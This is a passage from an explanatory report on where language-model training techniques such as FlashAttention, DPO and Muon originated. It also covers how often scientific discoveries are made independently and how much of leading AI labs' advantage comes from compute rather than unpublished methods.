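### FlashAttention

Outsiders also found a faster way to compute attention without changing the result. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) based *FlashAttention* on the observation that, when computing attention, GPUs spend much of their time moving numbers rather than doing arithmetic. An A100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which it can read at up to 2 terabytes per second. It also has a total of about 20 megabytes of memory on the chip itself, which is roughly ten times faster.

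Standard attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens and writes the table of scores to main memory. It then reads the scores back to convert them into weights, writes the weights to memory, and reads those back too. The table grows with the square of the text's length, so for 128,000 tokens it has about 16 billion entries per attention head.

FlashAttention processes the table in blocks small enough to fit on the chip and never stores the whole thing. The difficulty is that each weight depends on the sum over all the scores in its row, including those in blocks the chip has not reached yet. The algorithm therefore keeps two running numbers for each row: m, the largest score so far, and ℓ, the sum of e^(score − m). When a second block arrives with its own values m′ and ℓ′, the program combines them:

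m_new = max(m, m′)

ℓ_new = ℓ · e^(m − m_new) + ℓ′ · e^(m′ − m_new)

For example, suppose the first block has scores of 1 and 3, and the second has 2 and 5. The first gives m = 3 and ℓ = 1.135, and the second gives m′ = 5 and ℓ′ = 1.050. The combined sum is 1.135 × e^(−2) + 1.050 = 1.203, the same as processing all four scores together. The program rescales the partial results in the same way.

Training needs the attention weights a second time, to calculate how to adjust the network. FlashAttention recalculates them from the saved values of m and ℓ instead of storing them. This means more arithmetic but far less traffic, as Dao and colleagues measured on a medium-sized GPT-2:

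| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Attention is only part of the computation in training, so whole training runs gained less. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with common open-source code. BERT trained 15% faster than Nvidia's record in MLPerf 1.1, an industry speed contest. Companies enter such contests with the fastest code they are willing to show, so Nvidia probably had nothing as fast in late 2021. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, puts the usual speedup at two to three times over standard attention in PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks.

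Google has the closest claim to having been first. In December 2021, Google researchers Markus Rabe and Charles Staats published a way to calculate exact attention without storing the full table. Their method saved memory but not time. Dao and colleagues describe both of their main techniques, working in blocks and recalculating, as well established, but write that the earlier implementations they knew of gave up speed to save memory. Google had therefore published part of the idea five months before the Stanford paper, but the speedup appears to have been new.

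OpenAI's use of FlashAttention is documented by August 2025 but probably started much earlier. Stanford released the code in 2022, and a lab could adopt it without changing what its models calculate.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF trains a separate reward model on human comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores that model gives the language model's outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single training stage can replace both. The method, DPO, follows from a few lines of algebra.

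RLHF looks for the model π with the highest average value of r − β · ln(π/π₀), the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. Earlier researchers had already solved this problem on paper. For any answer y to a given prompt, the best possible model assigns the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

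r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z

The Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, uses only the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · ln Z, and it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives

loss = −ln σ(β · ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β · ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)))

where y₁ is the answer people preferred and y₂ is the one they rejected. Everything in this loss is a probability that the language model or its starting version can supply. A developer can therefore train directly on the comparisons, with no reward model and no need to generate new answers during training.

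This is the earlier RLHF example in reverse. If β is 0.1 and training has multiplied the odds of one answer over another by 148, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × ln 148 = 0.5.

Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of online posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with PPO. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. When people compared the two methods' summaries of online posts, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how DPO compares with RLHF at a leading lab. In the dialogue experiments, the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters, which suggests that the public versions of RLHF were weak.

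The Stanford group's experiments relied on data that leading labs had made freely available. The summary comparisons came from OpenAI's 2020 paper, and the dialogues from a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. Without this data, the group would have had to pay people for tens of thousands of judgments.

Developers trailing the leading labs adopted DPO quickly. Mistral used it for the chat version of Mixtral in December 2023. Meta, which was close to the frontier in 2024, used it for Llama 3 and reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO on large models. OpenAI began letting customers tune its models with DPO in December 2024. These examples don't show whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the three developers that matter most here, use DPO on their own flagship models.

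A leading lab might have found direct preference optimization (DPO) before it was published in 2023, because the RLHF objective had been public since 2019 and the remaining steps of the derivation take about half a page. But nobody at a leading lab seems to have claimed this.

### Muon

Muon is a newer case, and leading labs have disclosed less about it. Keller Jordan and several collaborators released it in late 2024. It is an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Muon treats all the adjustments for one layer as a single matrix, while AdamW, the optimizer most developers use, sets the size of each weight's adjustment separately.

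Such a matrix usually pushes the layer strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Muon makes the pushes roughly equal, so the network also learns from the weak directions. Finding the directions exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies a short formula five times, using only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. Each pass changes the strength s of every direction to

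3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

If a matrix has two directions with strengths of 0.995 and 0.1, five passes change those strengths to 0.70 and 0.71. They are only approximately equal, but that is good enough for training.

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as saying he doesn't trust good-looking results in optimizer papers: "I only trust speedruns." The PyPI page *Muon optimizer* credits Muon with making the speedrun record 1.35 times faster. Muon also cut the time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one A100 from 3.3 seconds to 2.6.

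These tests were so small that it was unclear whether Muon would work for a large model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried it by training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 5.7 trillion tokens of text. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Muon needed two changes: a steady shrinking of the weights, borrowed from AdamW, and a correction to the size of each update. Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* says Moonshot reported that using Muon was equivalent to about doubling the compute. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025, with a variant called MuonClip, which limits attention scores when they grow too large. varunneal lists GLM 4.5, from another Chinese developer, as a second large model trained with Muon.

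The size of Muon's benefit is still disputed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* (2025) carefully tuned each optimizer it compared and found that the advantage of Muon's family over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. It also found that tuning a single setting could make a commonly used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast, so some of the gains in other papers probably came from comparing a tuned optimizer with an untuned one. *Dion* (2025) gives Muon a theoretical overhead of 0.5% for a model as large as Meta's Llama 3 405B, but notes that existing software repeats some of the work on many GPUs, which raises the actual overhead.

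Larger tests have been more favorable. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, using about 5 × 10^22 operations, roughly a tenth of the compute used to train Gopher. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both models. It also kept improving as each training step processed more text, while AdamW did not. Larger steps are useful to a large lab because they let it spread the work over more chips.

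Muon's use is documented at follower developers, but no public document shows it in a flagship model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so whether those three labs use it is unknown. OpenAI did not name the optimizer it used for gpt-oss. Google had less need of Muon than most, because its researchers had published a closely related optimizer, Shampoo, in 2018.

### Hiring the inventor

A lab can also hire a technique's inventor. Philippe Tillet created Triton at Harvard and published it in 2019. He later moved to OpenAI, which developed Triton further, and he contributed to gpt-oss. Jordan joined OpenAI soon after releasing Muon. Su, who invented RoPE, went to Moonshot and wrote the company's explanation of why it chose Muon, as the blogger chizkidd (2026) notes.

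The code was free, so none of these companies had to hire anyone to get the published technique. Hiring gave them people who knew which variations had failed and who might find the next improvement. Whatever these people invent after they move may stay private, even though their earlier work was public. Jordan's move is weak evidence that OpenAI uses Muon, since a lab may hire someone for their ability without adopting their best-known work.

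Hiring also makes it harder to separate outside work from inside work. OpenAI's own engineers contributed a great deal to the version of Triton it used in 2025, even though the paper OpenAI cites for Triton came from a university.

### Cheap tests and public data

All four techniques took little computing power to test. Su and colleagues used eight GPUs, and a run in the Muon contest takes minutes. Dao and colleagues needed one GPU to show that their attention code was faster.

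The techniques that labs adopted were also easy for other researchers to check. FlashAttention gives the same output as standard attention, so anyone can run both and compare the times. A better position encoding or optimizer lowers the loss within a short training run. DPO was somewhat harder to check because someone has to judge the model's answers, but GPT-4 was usable as a judge by 2023.

None of the four depended on private data. OpenAI needed customers' prompts to find out what people wanted from InstructGPT, and the Chinchilla paper used more than 400 training runs to correct an earlier scaling law. An outsider could have thought of either project but would have struggled to carry it out. Some outside techniques, such as DeepSeek's latent attention, did need substantial resources, but they came from companies that were training large models themselves.

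Outsiders probably found these techniques first because far more people work outside the leading labs than inside them, and there are thousands of possible small changes to a transformer, most of which do not help. The low cost of testing doesn't explain it, because a leading lab could have run the same tests, and Google did find several techniques of this kind, including SwiGLU and grouped-query attention. Public testing then filters out many of the changes that don't work. By the time Google trained PaLM, EleutherAI had already tried RoPE in several codebases and at several model sizes. A lab choosing from techniques that have held up in public tests takes much less risk than one testing its own staff's untried ideas. It still has to confirm that the benefit lasts in a large model, where many optimizers have helped less than expected.

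AI agents may reduce this advantage of numbers. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported that agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic had spent two weeks trying to improve the optimizer in a version of the speedrun. They made about 10,000 training runs in about 14,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $28,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The best result reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. That improvement is small, but a leading lab could afford to run such searches all the time and would not have to publish the results.

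## How often do several groups find the same technique at about the same time?

Researchers inside and outside the leading labs read the same papers and try to improve the same kinds of model, so two groups sometimes find the same technique independently. Sociologists call this *multiple discovery*. Where it is common, a lab is more likely to have a technique before an outsider publishes it, and someone else is more likely to find the technique if the outsider doesn't. Studies of other sciences suggest that multiple discovery affects only a few percent of ordinary projects, but probably a much larger share of obviously promising ones.

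### Are discoveries inevitable?

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. It concludes that an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor once its preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He believed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his findings unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries independently.

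Critics replied that many of the supposed duplicates were not the same. *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (Bikard, 2013) recounts the dispute. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that Ogburn and Thomas had counted the electric telegraph as one invention, although Morse's telegraph differed from his rivals'. Don Patinkin, a historian of economics, asked whether an alleged co-discoverer had "really meant it" or had only mentioned in passing an idea that someone else made central. The number of multiples therefore depends on how similar two results must be to count as the same.

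### Four pairs in deep learning

Machine learning has several well-known pairs. Their similarity is often easier to judge, because one can compare the equations.

| Technique | First group | Second group | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | University of Amsterdam, December 2013 | DeepMind, January 2014 | Same central method |
| Gumbel-softmax, or Concrete, distribution | DeepMind and Oxford, November 2016 | Google Brain and others, November 2016 | Same formula |
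| Speculative decoding | Google, November 2022 | DeepMind, February 2023 | Same procedure |
| Sparse autoencoders for interpretability | EleutherAI and others, September 2023 | Anthropic, October 2023 | Same basic design, tested on different models |

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers, with some randomness, and then rebuilds it. The randomness is a problem for training, which works by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the result. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) solved this by writing the random number as z = μ + σε. The network produces μ and σ, and ε is noise that doesn't depend on the network, so z changes smoothly when the weights do. Danilo Rezende and colleagues at DeepMind published the same method about four weeks later. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) credits a third group,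 Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla, with finding it independently too.

Google and DeepMind published papers nine weeks apart on speculative decoding, a technique that makes a language model write faster. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gave it q, the system keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. It then corrects for the rejected tokens so that the output follows exactly the large model's probabilities. Both groups used this rule and reported that the technique at least doubled the speed. DeepMind published second but had probably begun its tests before Google's paper came out, though nine weeks is long enough for a capable team to have started afterward.

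Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find the concepts that a model's internal numbers represent, are the weakest of the four cases because both of the 2023 groups were developing an idea that was already public. Anthropic had discussed the general approach publicly in September 2022, and Lee Sharkey and colleagues had posted early results that December.

### One formula under two names

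The Gumbel-softmax and Concrete papers are the clearest duplicates. Suppose part of a network has to choose among three options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Training needs an output that changes smoothly with the probabilities, but a small change in them usually leaves the choice the same and occasionally switches it. The rewriting trick for variational autoencoders doesn't help because it only works for quantities that can vary continuously.

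Both teams started from an older method called the Gumbel-Max trick. It takes the logarithm of each probability, adds random noise of a particular kind (Gumbel noise) and picks the option with the highest total, which selects each option with exactly the right probability. Both replaced "pick the highest" with a softmax, which gives every option a share. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, wrote the share of option i as

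y_i = e^((ln π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^((ln π_j + g_j)/τ)

and Maddison and colleagues wrote the share of option k as

X_k = e^((ln α_k + G_k)/λ) / Σ_i e^((ln α_i + G_i)/λ)

In both formulas, g or G is the noise, and τ or λ is a "temperature" that controls how close the result is to a definite choice. The only difference is that the π values must add up to 1 and the α values don't have to. This doesn't affect the result, because multiplying every α by ten adds the same amount to every logarithm, which cancels in the fraction.

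For example, let the noise for the three options be 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang: π | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Maddison: α | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Share at temperature 1, either formula | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Share at temperature 0.1, either formula | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000 |

At the lower temperature, the result is almost a definite choice of option 2, but it still changes smoothly with the probabilities. The two teams also derived the same equation for how likely each set of shares is, though they arranged it differently.

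Maddison and colleagues put that likelihood equation into the quantity they were optimizing, but Jang and colleagues did not. Jang and colleagues also offered a version that makes a definite choice when the network runs and uses the smooth shares only to calculate the adjustments. Either paper alone would have shown a reader how to train a network through a discrete choice, though a strict critic could count them as two contributions because of these differences. Researchers soon treated the names as interchangeable. For example, *Stochastic Sequential Neural Networks with Structured Inference* (2017) applies "the Gumbel Softmax transformation" to get a variable that it labels "Concrete".

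### Measured rates

A list of pairs doesn't show how common pairs are, because it leaves out everything that only one group found. Structural biology has better records. Journals require scientists to deposit the protein structures they work out in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps them confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) looked for cases in which a second team had deposited a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's became public, so the second team had finished without seeing the first team's structure.

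They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%. In one, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden the next spring and published two months earlier.

Being scooped did less damage than scientists expected. Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the papers that beat them, which left them with 44% of the pair's total. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the actual figure was about 3%. The biologists overestimated how often rivals would publish the same thing first, and AI researchers may do so as well.

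The 5% figure leaves out teams that gave up or changed direction before depositing anything, so the full rate of overlap is higher. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews other methods, which give figures of a few percent or less.

| Field and period | What counts as a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and natural sciences, 1966 | A scientist reports that someone has already published their current project | 1.2% of scientists |
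| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduce the same lasting technical term in one year | 5.6% of terms |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office rules on who invented something first | About 0.02% of patents |

Clancy doubles the 1966 figure to about 2.5% per project, because the average respondent was probably only halfway through. He thinks the 5.6% figure is too high, since one author may have written several of the papers. The patent figure covers only formal disputes, so it is a poor measure of how often inventors have the same idea.

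Michaël Bikard used citations to find duplicate discoveries. When two teams share credit for a discovery, later authors tend to cite both papers in the same parentheses. In his 2013 thesis, Bikard searched the reference lists of about 42,000 articles from 15 leading journals and found 720 pairs of papers that others consistently cited this way. The papers in a pair came out an average of 1.8 months apart. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, automated the search with openly available sources. The resulting dataset has 10,927 pairs, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

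The gap of 1.8 months does not measure how long a substitute takes to appear, because Bikard's thesis considered only papers published in the same or adjacent calendar years and could not have found a twin that came three years later. The gap also reflects journals delaying some papers or speeding them up, since 267 of the 720 pairs appeared in the same issue of the same journal. His method also can't show how often simultaneous discoveries happen, because it can detect only well-cited papers, and most papers are not well cited.

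Machine learning has no counterpart to the Protein Data Bank, so nobody can count races between groups in the same way. The rate could be higher than in biology, because many groups work on the same benchmarks and an experiment may take days instead of months. But researchers often post a paper online as soon as they finish it, which leaves less time for a rival to finish independently. Any count based on papers would also miss the cases that matter most here, where a leading lab finds a technique and doesn't publish it.

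### Counting results and counting finders

Even a reliable count of multiples would not directly give the chance that someone else would have found a particular result. Bikard describes an analogy from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in which a thousand blindfolded people each grab one of a thousand apples at random. Each apple is a possible discovery, and each hand on it is a discoverer. The number of hands on an apple very nearly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of exactly n hands is about e^(−1)/n!.

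| Hands on the apple | Apples | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 0 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 | 368 |
| 3 | 61 | 184 |
| 4 or more | 19 | 80 |

People grab 632 of the apples, and 264 of those have more than one hand on them, so 42% of the discovered results are multiples. But 632 of the thousand people are sharing an apple, so each discoverer has a 63% chance that somebody else has made the same discovery. The second figure is higher because an apple with three hands on it counts once among the apples and three times among the people.

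Another way to get the 63% is to pick one person and count only the other 999 people's hands. They reach at random, so the number of their hands on that person's apple also has a mean of almost exactly 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63. This is the figure to use when asking whether a result would have appeared without its author. The 63% is a share of pickers, although Bikard gives it as the share of picked apples that end in multiple discovery.

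The same distinction applies to the protein data, where Hill and Stein's 5% is a share of projects. Clancy reports from an earlier draft of their paper that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

Price's model assumes that every discovery is equally easy to make. Suppose instead that half of the possible discoveries are made by an average of 0.1 people each and the other half by an average of 1.9. The overall mean is still 1, but someone who makes a discovery in the first half has only a 10% chance that anyone else makes it too, compared with 85% in the second half. Real research is probably closer to this. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins in Hill and Stein's data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Proteins that several teams solved independently also led to more citations, 26 in five years compared with 17.

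If AI research is similar, the average rate is not very informative about any particular paper. Many groups had an obvious reason to try to make language models reason better or run faster. Far fewer would have thought of adding 1 to the denominator of the attention formula, as Evan Miller did on his blog.

### How independent are independent discoveries?

Price's pickers are blindfolded, but researchers can see what others are working on. The Gumbel-softmax and Concrete papers came from closely connected groups. Shixiang Gu, who worked on the first, and Andriy Mnih, who worked on the second, had co-written a paper on nearly the same problem that appeared earlier in 2016. Jang and colleagues, who wrote the Gumbel-softmax paper, cited a 2014 paper by Maddison for the Gumbel-Max trick. They worked at Google Brain and Maddison's team worked at DeepMind, so both groups had the same parent company.

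None of this shows that the idea passed from one team to the other. Jang and colleagues wrote that Maddison's team had discovered the distribution independently, and Maddison's team called the work concurrent. But the two discoveries had common causes. Both might have come later without the 2014 paper, so having two discoverers doesn't make the result twice as secure. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day, but both followed OpenAI's announcement of o1.

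Participants sometimes disagree about whether their discoveries were independent. Bikard interviewed ten scientists from his pairs. Nine mentioned the other paper before he asked about it, and the tenth told him angrily that the idea had been stolen. In AI, even a hint from a friend at another lab that something works can prompt a second discovery without leaving any record.

Simultaneous discoveries are also more memorable, which makes them seem more common than they are. People retell the story of Newton and Leibniz inventing calculus because there were two of them, and the four deep-learning pairs above are famous partly for the same reason. It is just as easy to list techniques with no well-known second discoverer, such as rotary position embeddings. But publication makes simultaneous discovery look rarer, because the people most likely to find a technique next read the paper and move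 on to something else. The lack of a second discoverer is therefore only weak evidence that no one else could have found the technique.

### How long until someone else finds it?

Someone else could have taken a month or 20 years to find the same idea. Clancy roughly estimates this delay by treating the chance of being scooped as a constant yearly chance, r, that another person publishes the idea. The probability that nobody else has published it after t years is then (1 − r)^t.

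| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still undiscovered after 20 years | Time until the odds reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 7 years |

Clancy's 10% is an illustrative figure for important ideas, not a measurement. Even that rate would mean a typical wait of seven years, longer than the time between GPT-3 and the models of 2026. Two groups would rarely finish within months of each other unless the rate were much higher or something prompted both at once.

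Nobody seems to have published the Gumbel-softmax formula until November 2016, almost three years after the ideas it combines were available. Maddison and colleagues trace the Gumbel-Max trick to work as early as 1959, and in December 2013 Kingma and Welling named the Gumbel distribution among those that their rewriting trick could handle. Two teams then published the formula within days of each other. Both submitted their papers to the same conference, and its deadline that week explains part of the coincidence. The teams may have had the idea months apart.

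Other ideas also took years to be found or applied. In 2018 two Nvidia researchers published the running softmax calculation central to FlashAttention, which came out four years later. The correction to OpenAI's scaling law took 26 months, although any leading lab could have afforded to check it. Limits such as computing power explain some delays better than a lack of people who could have found the idea. Mixture-of-experts dates from 1991, but huge language models built from experts would have been impractical on the computers of the time.

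The Cold War came closest to a real test of what happens when two groups can't read each other's work. Clancy draws on economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran's study of American and Soviet mathematicians, who had limited contact for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had spent 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve. When contact resumed around 1990, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians also began citing Soviet papers much more often.

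Rival AI labs probably duplicate each other's work more than Soviet and American mathematicians did. Soviet mathematicians often followed a famous teacher into a specialty that few Americans worked in, while AI labs train similar networks on similar chips and compete on many of the same tests.

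## How much of the leading labs' advantage comes from unpublished techniques?

If rival labs often duplicate each other's discoveries, an unpublished technique should not keep any lab far ahead for long. Outsiders can't list the labs' secret techniques, but they can estimate how well a lab's models perform for the compute it used and how long other developers take to match them. Both measures suggest that compute explains most of the leading labs' advantage, though neither cleanly separates the effect of secret techniques from that of better data.

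### What separates 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and estimated its training compute with C = 6ND. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

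Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and keeps rising as the score approaches 100%. The period term measures how much models improved over time at the same compute, which the researchers treat as progress shared by the whole field. The developer term is a company's lasting advantage over small developers, which they call its "secret sauce". The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

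The fitted β was 0.789, so ten times the compute would lift a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute:

M = 10^(effect/β)

The period effect for models released from July 2024 on was 0.692, relative to models from before October 2023. This gives M = 10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5, so an early model needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a late one. Developer effects ranged from 2.3 times for DeepSeek to about 61 times for Microsoft and Nvidia. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

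| Factor | Share of the variation in scores |
|---|---|
| Compute | 32% for all models, 45% for ten major developers |
| Shared progress | 3–10%, depending on the sample |
| Developer | 14–34%, depending on the sample |
| Individual model | 32–47%, depending on the sample |

Compute mattered most at the frontier. The best model in the early period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the late period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%.

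| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (parts are rounded) | +2.5 |

The extra compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. The model term is negative because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. Mertens and colleagues also split each model's overall performance this way. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which they summarize as 80–90% at the frontier.

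### Efficiency is hard to measure when compute is secret

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, so the study relied on an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That looks high, given that Epoch AI puts xAI's later Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels both figures speculative. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and the model term would rise from −1.3 to about −0.5. Compute would still be the largest factor, but OpenAI would look much more efficient, so overestimating a lab's compute hides the contribution of any unpublished techniques it has.

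Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on such estimates, and compute still dominated. But this check removes large proprietary models, which matter most here.

Even with those models included, the results are too uncertain to show much about OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's developer effect is equivalent to about ten times the compute of a small developer, but the standard error is so large that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 550 times. Anthropic's effect is about as uncertain. When the researchers looked only at the larger models from major developers, OpenAI was roughly four times as efficient as DeepSeek, but that difference is smaller than the standard error on OpenAI's effect alone.

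The phrase "secret sauce" is also misleading. Mertens and colleagues define it to include high-quality data, teacher models for distillation, and engineering skill, so it is not a count of unpublished techniques. Microsoft and Nvidia had the largest effects but not the strongest models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by other models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and distilling the original into the smaller version. Both published papers about these methods.

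The study's main example of efficiency, Minitron 4B, slightly outscored an earlier Google model with a fiftieth of the compute, but that compute figure evidently leaves out the training of the larger Nvidia model it was made from. The study assigns Minitron 10^21.4 operations, which is about what a 4-billion-parameter model needs to train on 100 billion tokens. Some of the "secret sauce" was therefore a published method applied to a model Nvidia had already trained.

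The main analysis also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1. When they are included, frontier progress appears to depend somewhat less on training compute. The exclusion matters because o1 was trained with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, one of the best-supported cases of a leading lab having a better method than others.

### Two published changes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied individual techniques instead of companies. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which techniques were responsible.

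Researchers removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual savings, including the one from replacing older networks with transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but they overlapped, so the measured total was only 7.9.

The move to transformers was different because its benefit grew with scale. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017, rose from about 8 times to 29 times as the target loss fell. The study extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and added the benefit of the Chinchilla correction, which rebalanced model size and data.

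| Change | Compute saving | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the savings multiply. Google and DeepMind had published both main changes, so 88% of the reconstructed progress came from work that anyone could read.

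This result depends on extrapolating far beyond the scale of the experiments. The largest transformer tested had about 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the scale in the table. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers made the difference between the two scaling exponents 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference.

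Gundlach and colleagues also assumed that developers followed OpenAI's 2020 scaling law until the Chinchilla paper and then switched. They acknowledge that many developers' recipes are unknown. OpenAI had already moved partway toward the corrected balance with GPT-3, so the actual benefit of switching may have been smaller.

A reconstruction from the literature can't include techniques that were never published, which is a larger problem for this question. The 88% is a share of only the progress that the researchers could account for. The earlier estimate is 6.5 times their total. Secret methods could explain some of that gap, as could better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and errors in the extrapolation. But there may be no gap to explain, since a critic they cite has argued that the earlier estimate is about ten times too high.

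The experiments suggest one way for a lab to gain a private advantage from a public technique. If a method looks only slightly better on small models but becomes much better on large ones, a university group may test it and reasonably give up. A lab that can afford a large test can discover the bigger improvement. OpenAI seems to have had this kind of knowledge about both mixture of experts and reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

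### Compute multipliers

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei called such improvements "compute multipliers". With a 2x multiplier, a lab can get the coding ability of a $10 million model for $5 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers many of these, mostly around 1.2x, sometimes around 2x, and occasionally around 10x. He guessed that progress of this kind had reached about 4x a year, up from the 1.68x a year estimated in a 2020 paper by his team.

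Two medium multipliers or eight small ones would be enough for a year's progress at that rate, if their effects multiplied fully. The overlap Gundlach and colleagues measured suggests a lab would need more.

Amodei did not say how many of these multipliers were unpublished and how many came from other people's papers. He was also arguing that DeepSeek's low costs were unremarkable, and his claim that American labs find such savings all the time supports that argument. It is only a claim that every frontier company regularly finds unpublished multipliers, though it would be surprising if companies with so many researchers found none.

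His estimate of four times a year is close to the shared progress in the 809 models. A gain of 7.5 times over the 19 or 20 months between the midpoints of the early and late periods is about 3.5 times a year. If both figures are right, most of what the leading labs gained also reached other developers fairly soon. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because in the regression all of that gain came by the first half of 2024 and none afterward.

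### How far behind open-weight models are

Most of the best open-weight models come from companies outside the leading labs, so the time these models take to match closed ones roughly measures how long the labs' advantages last.

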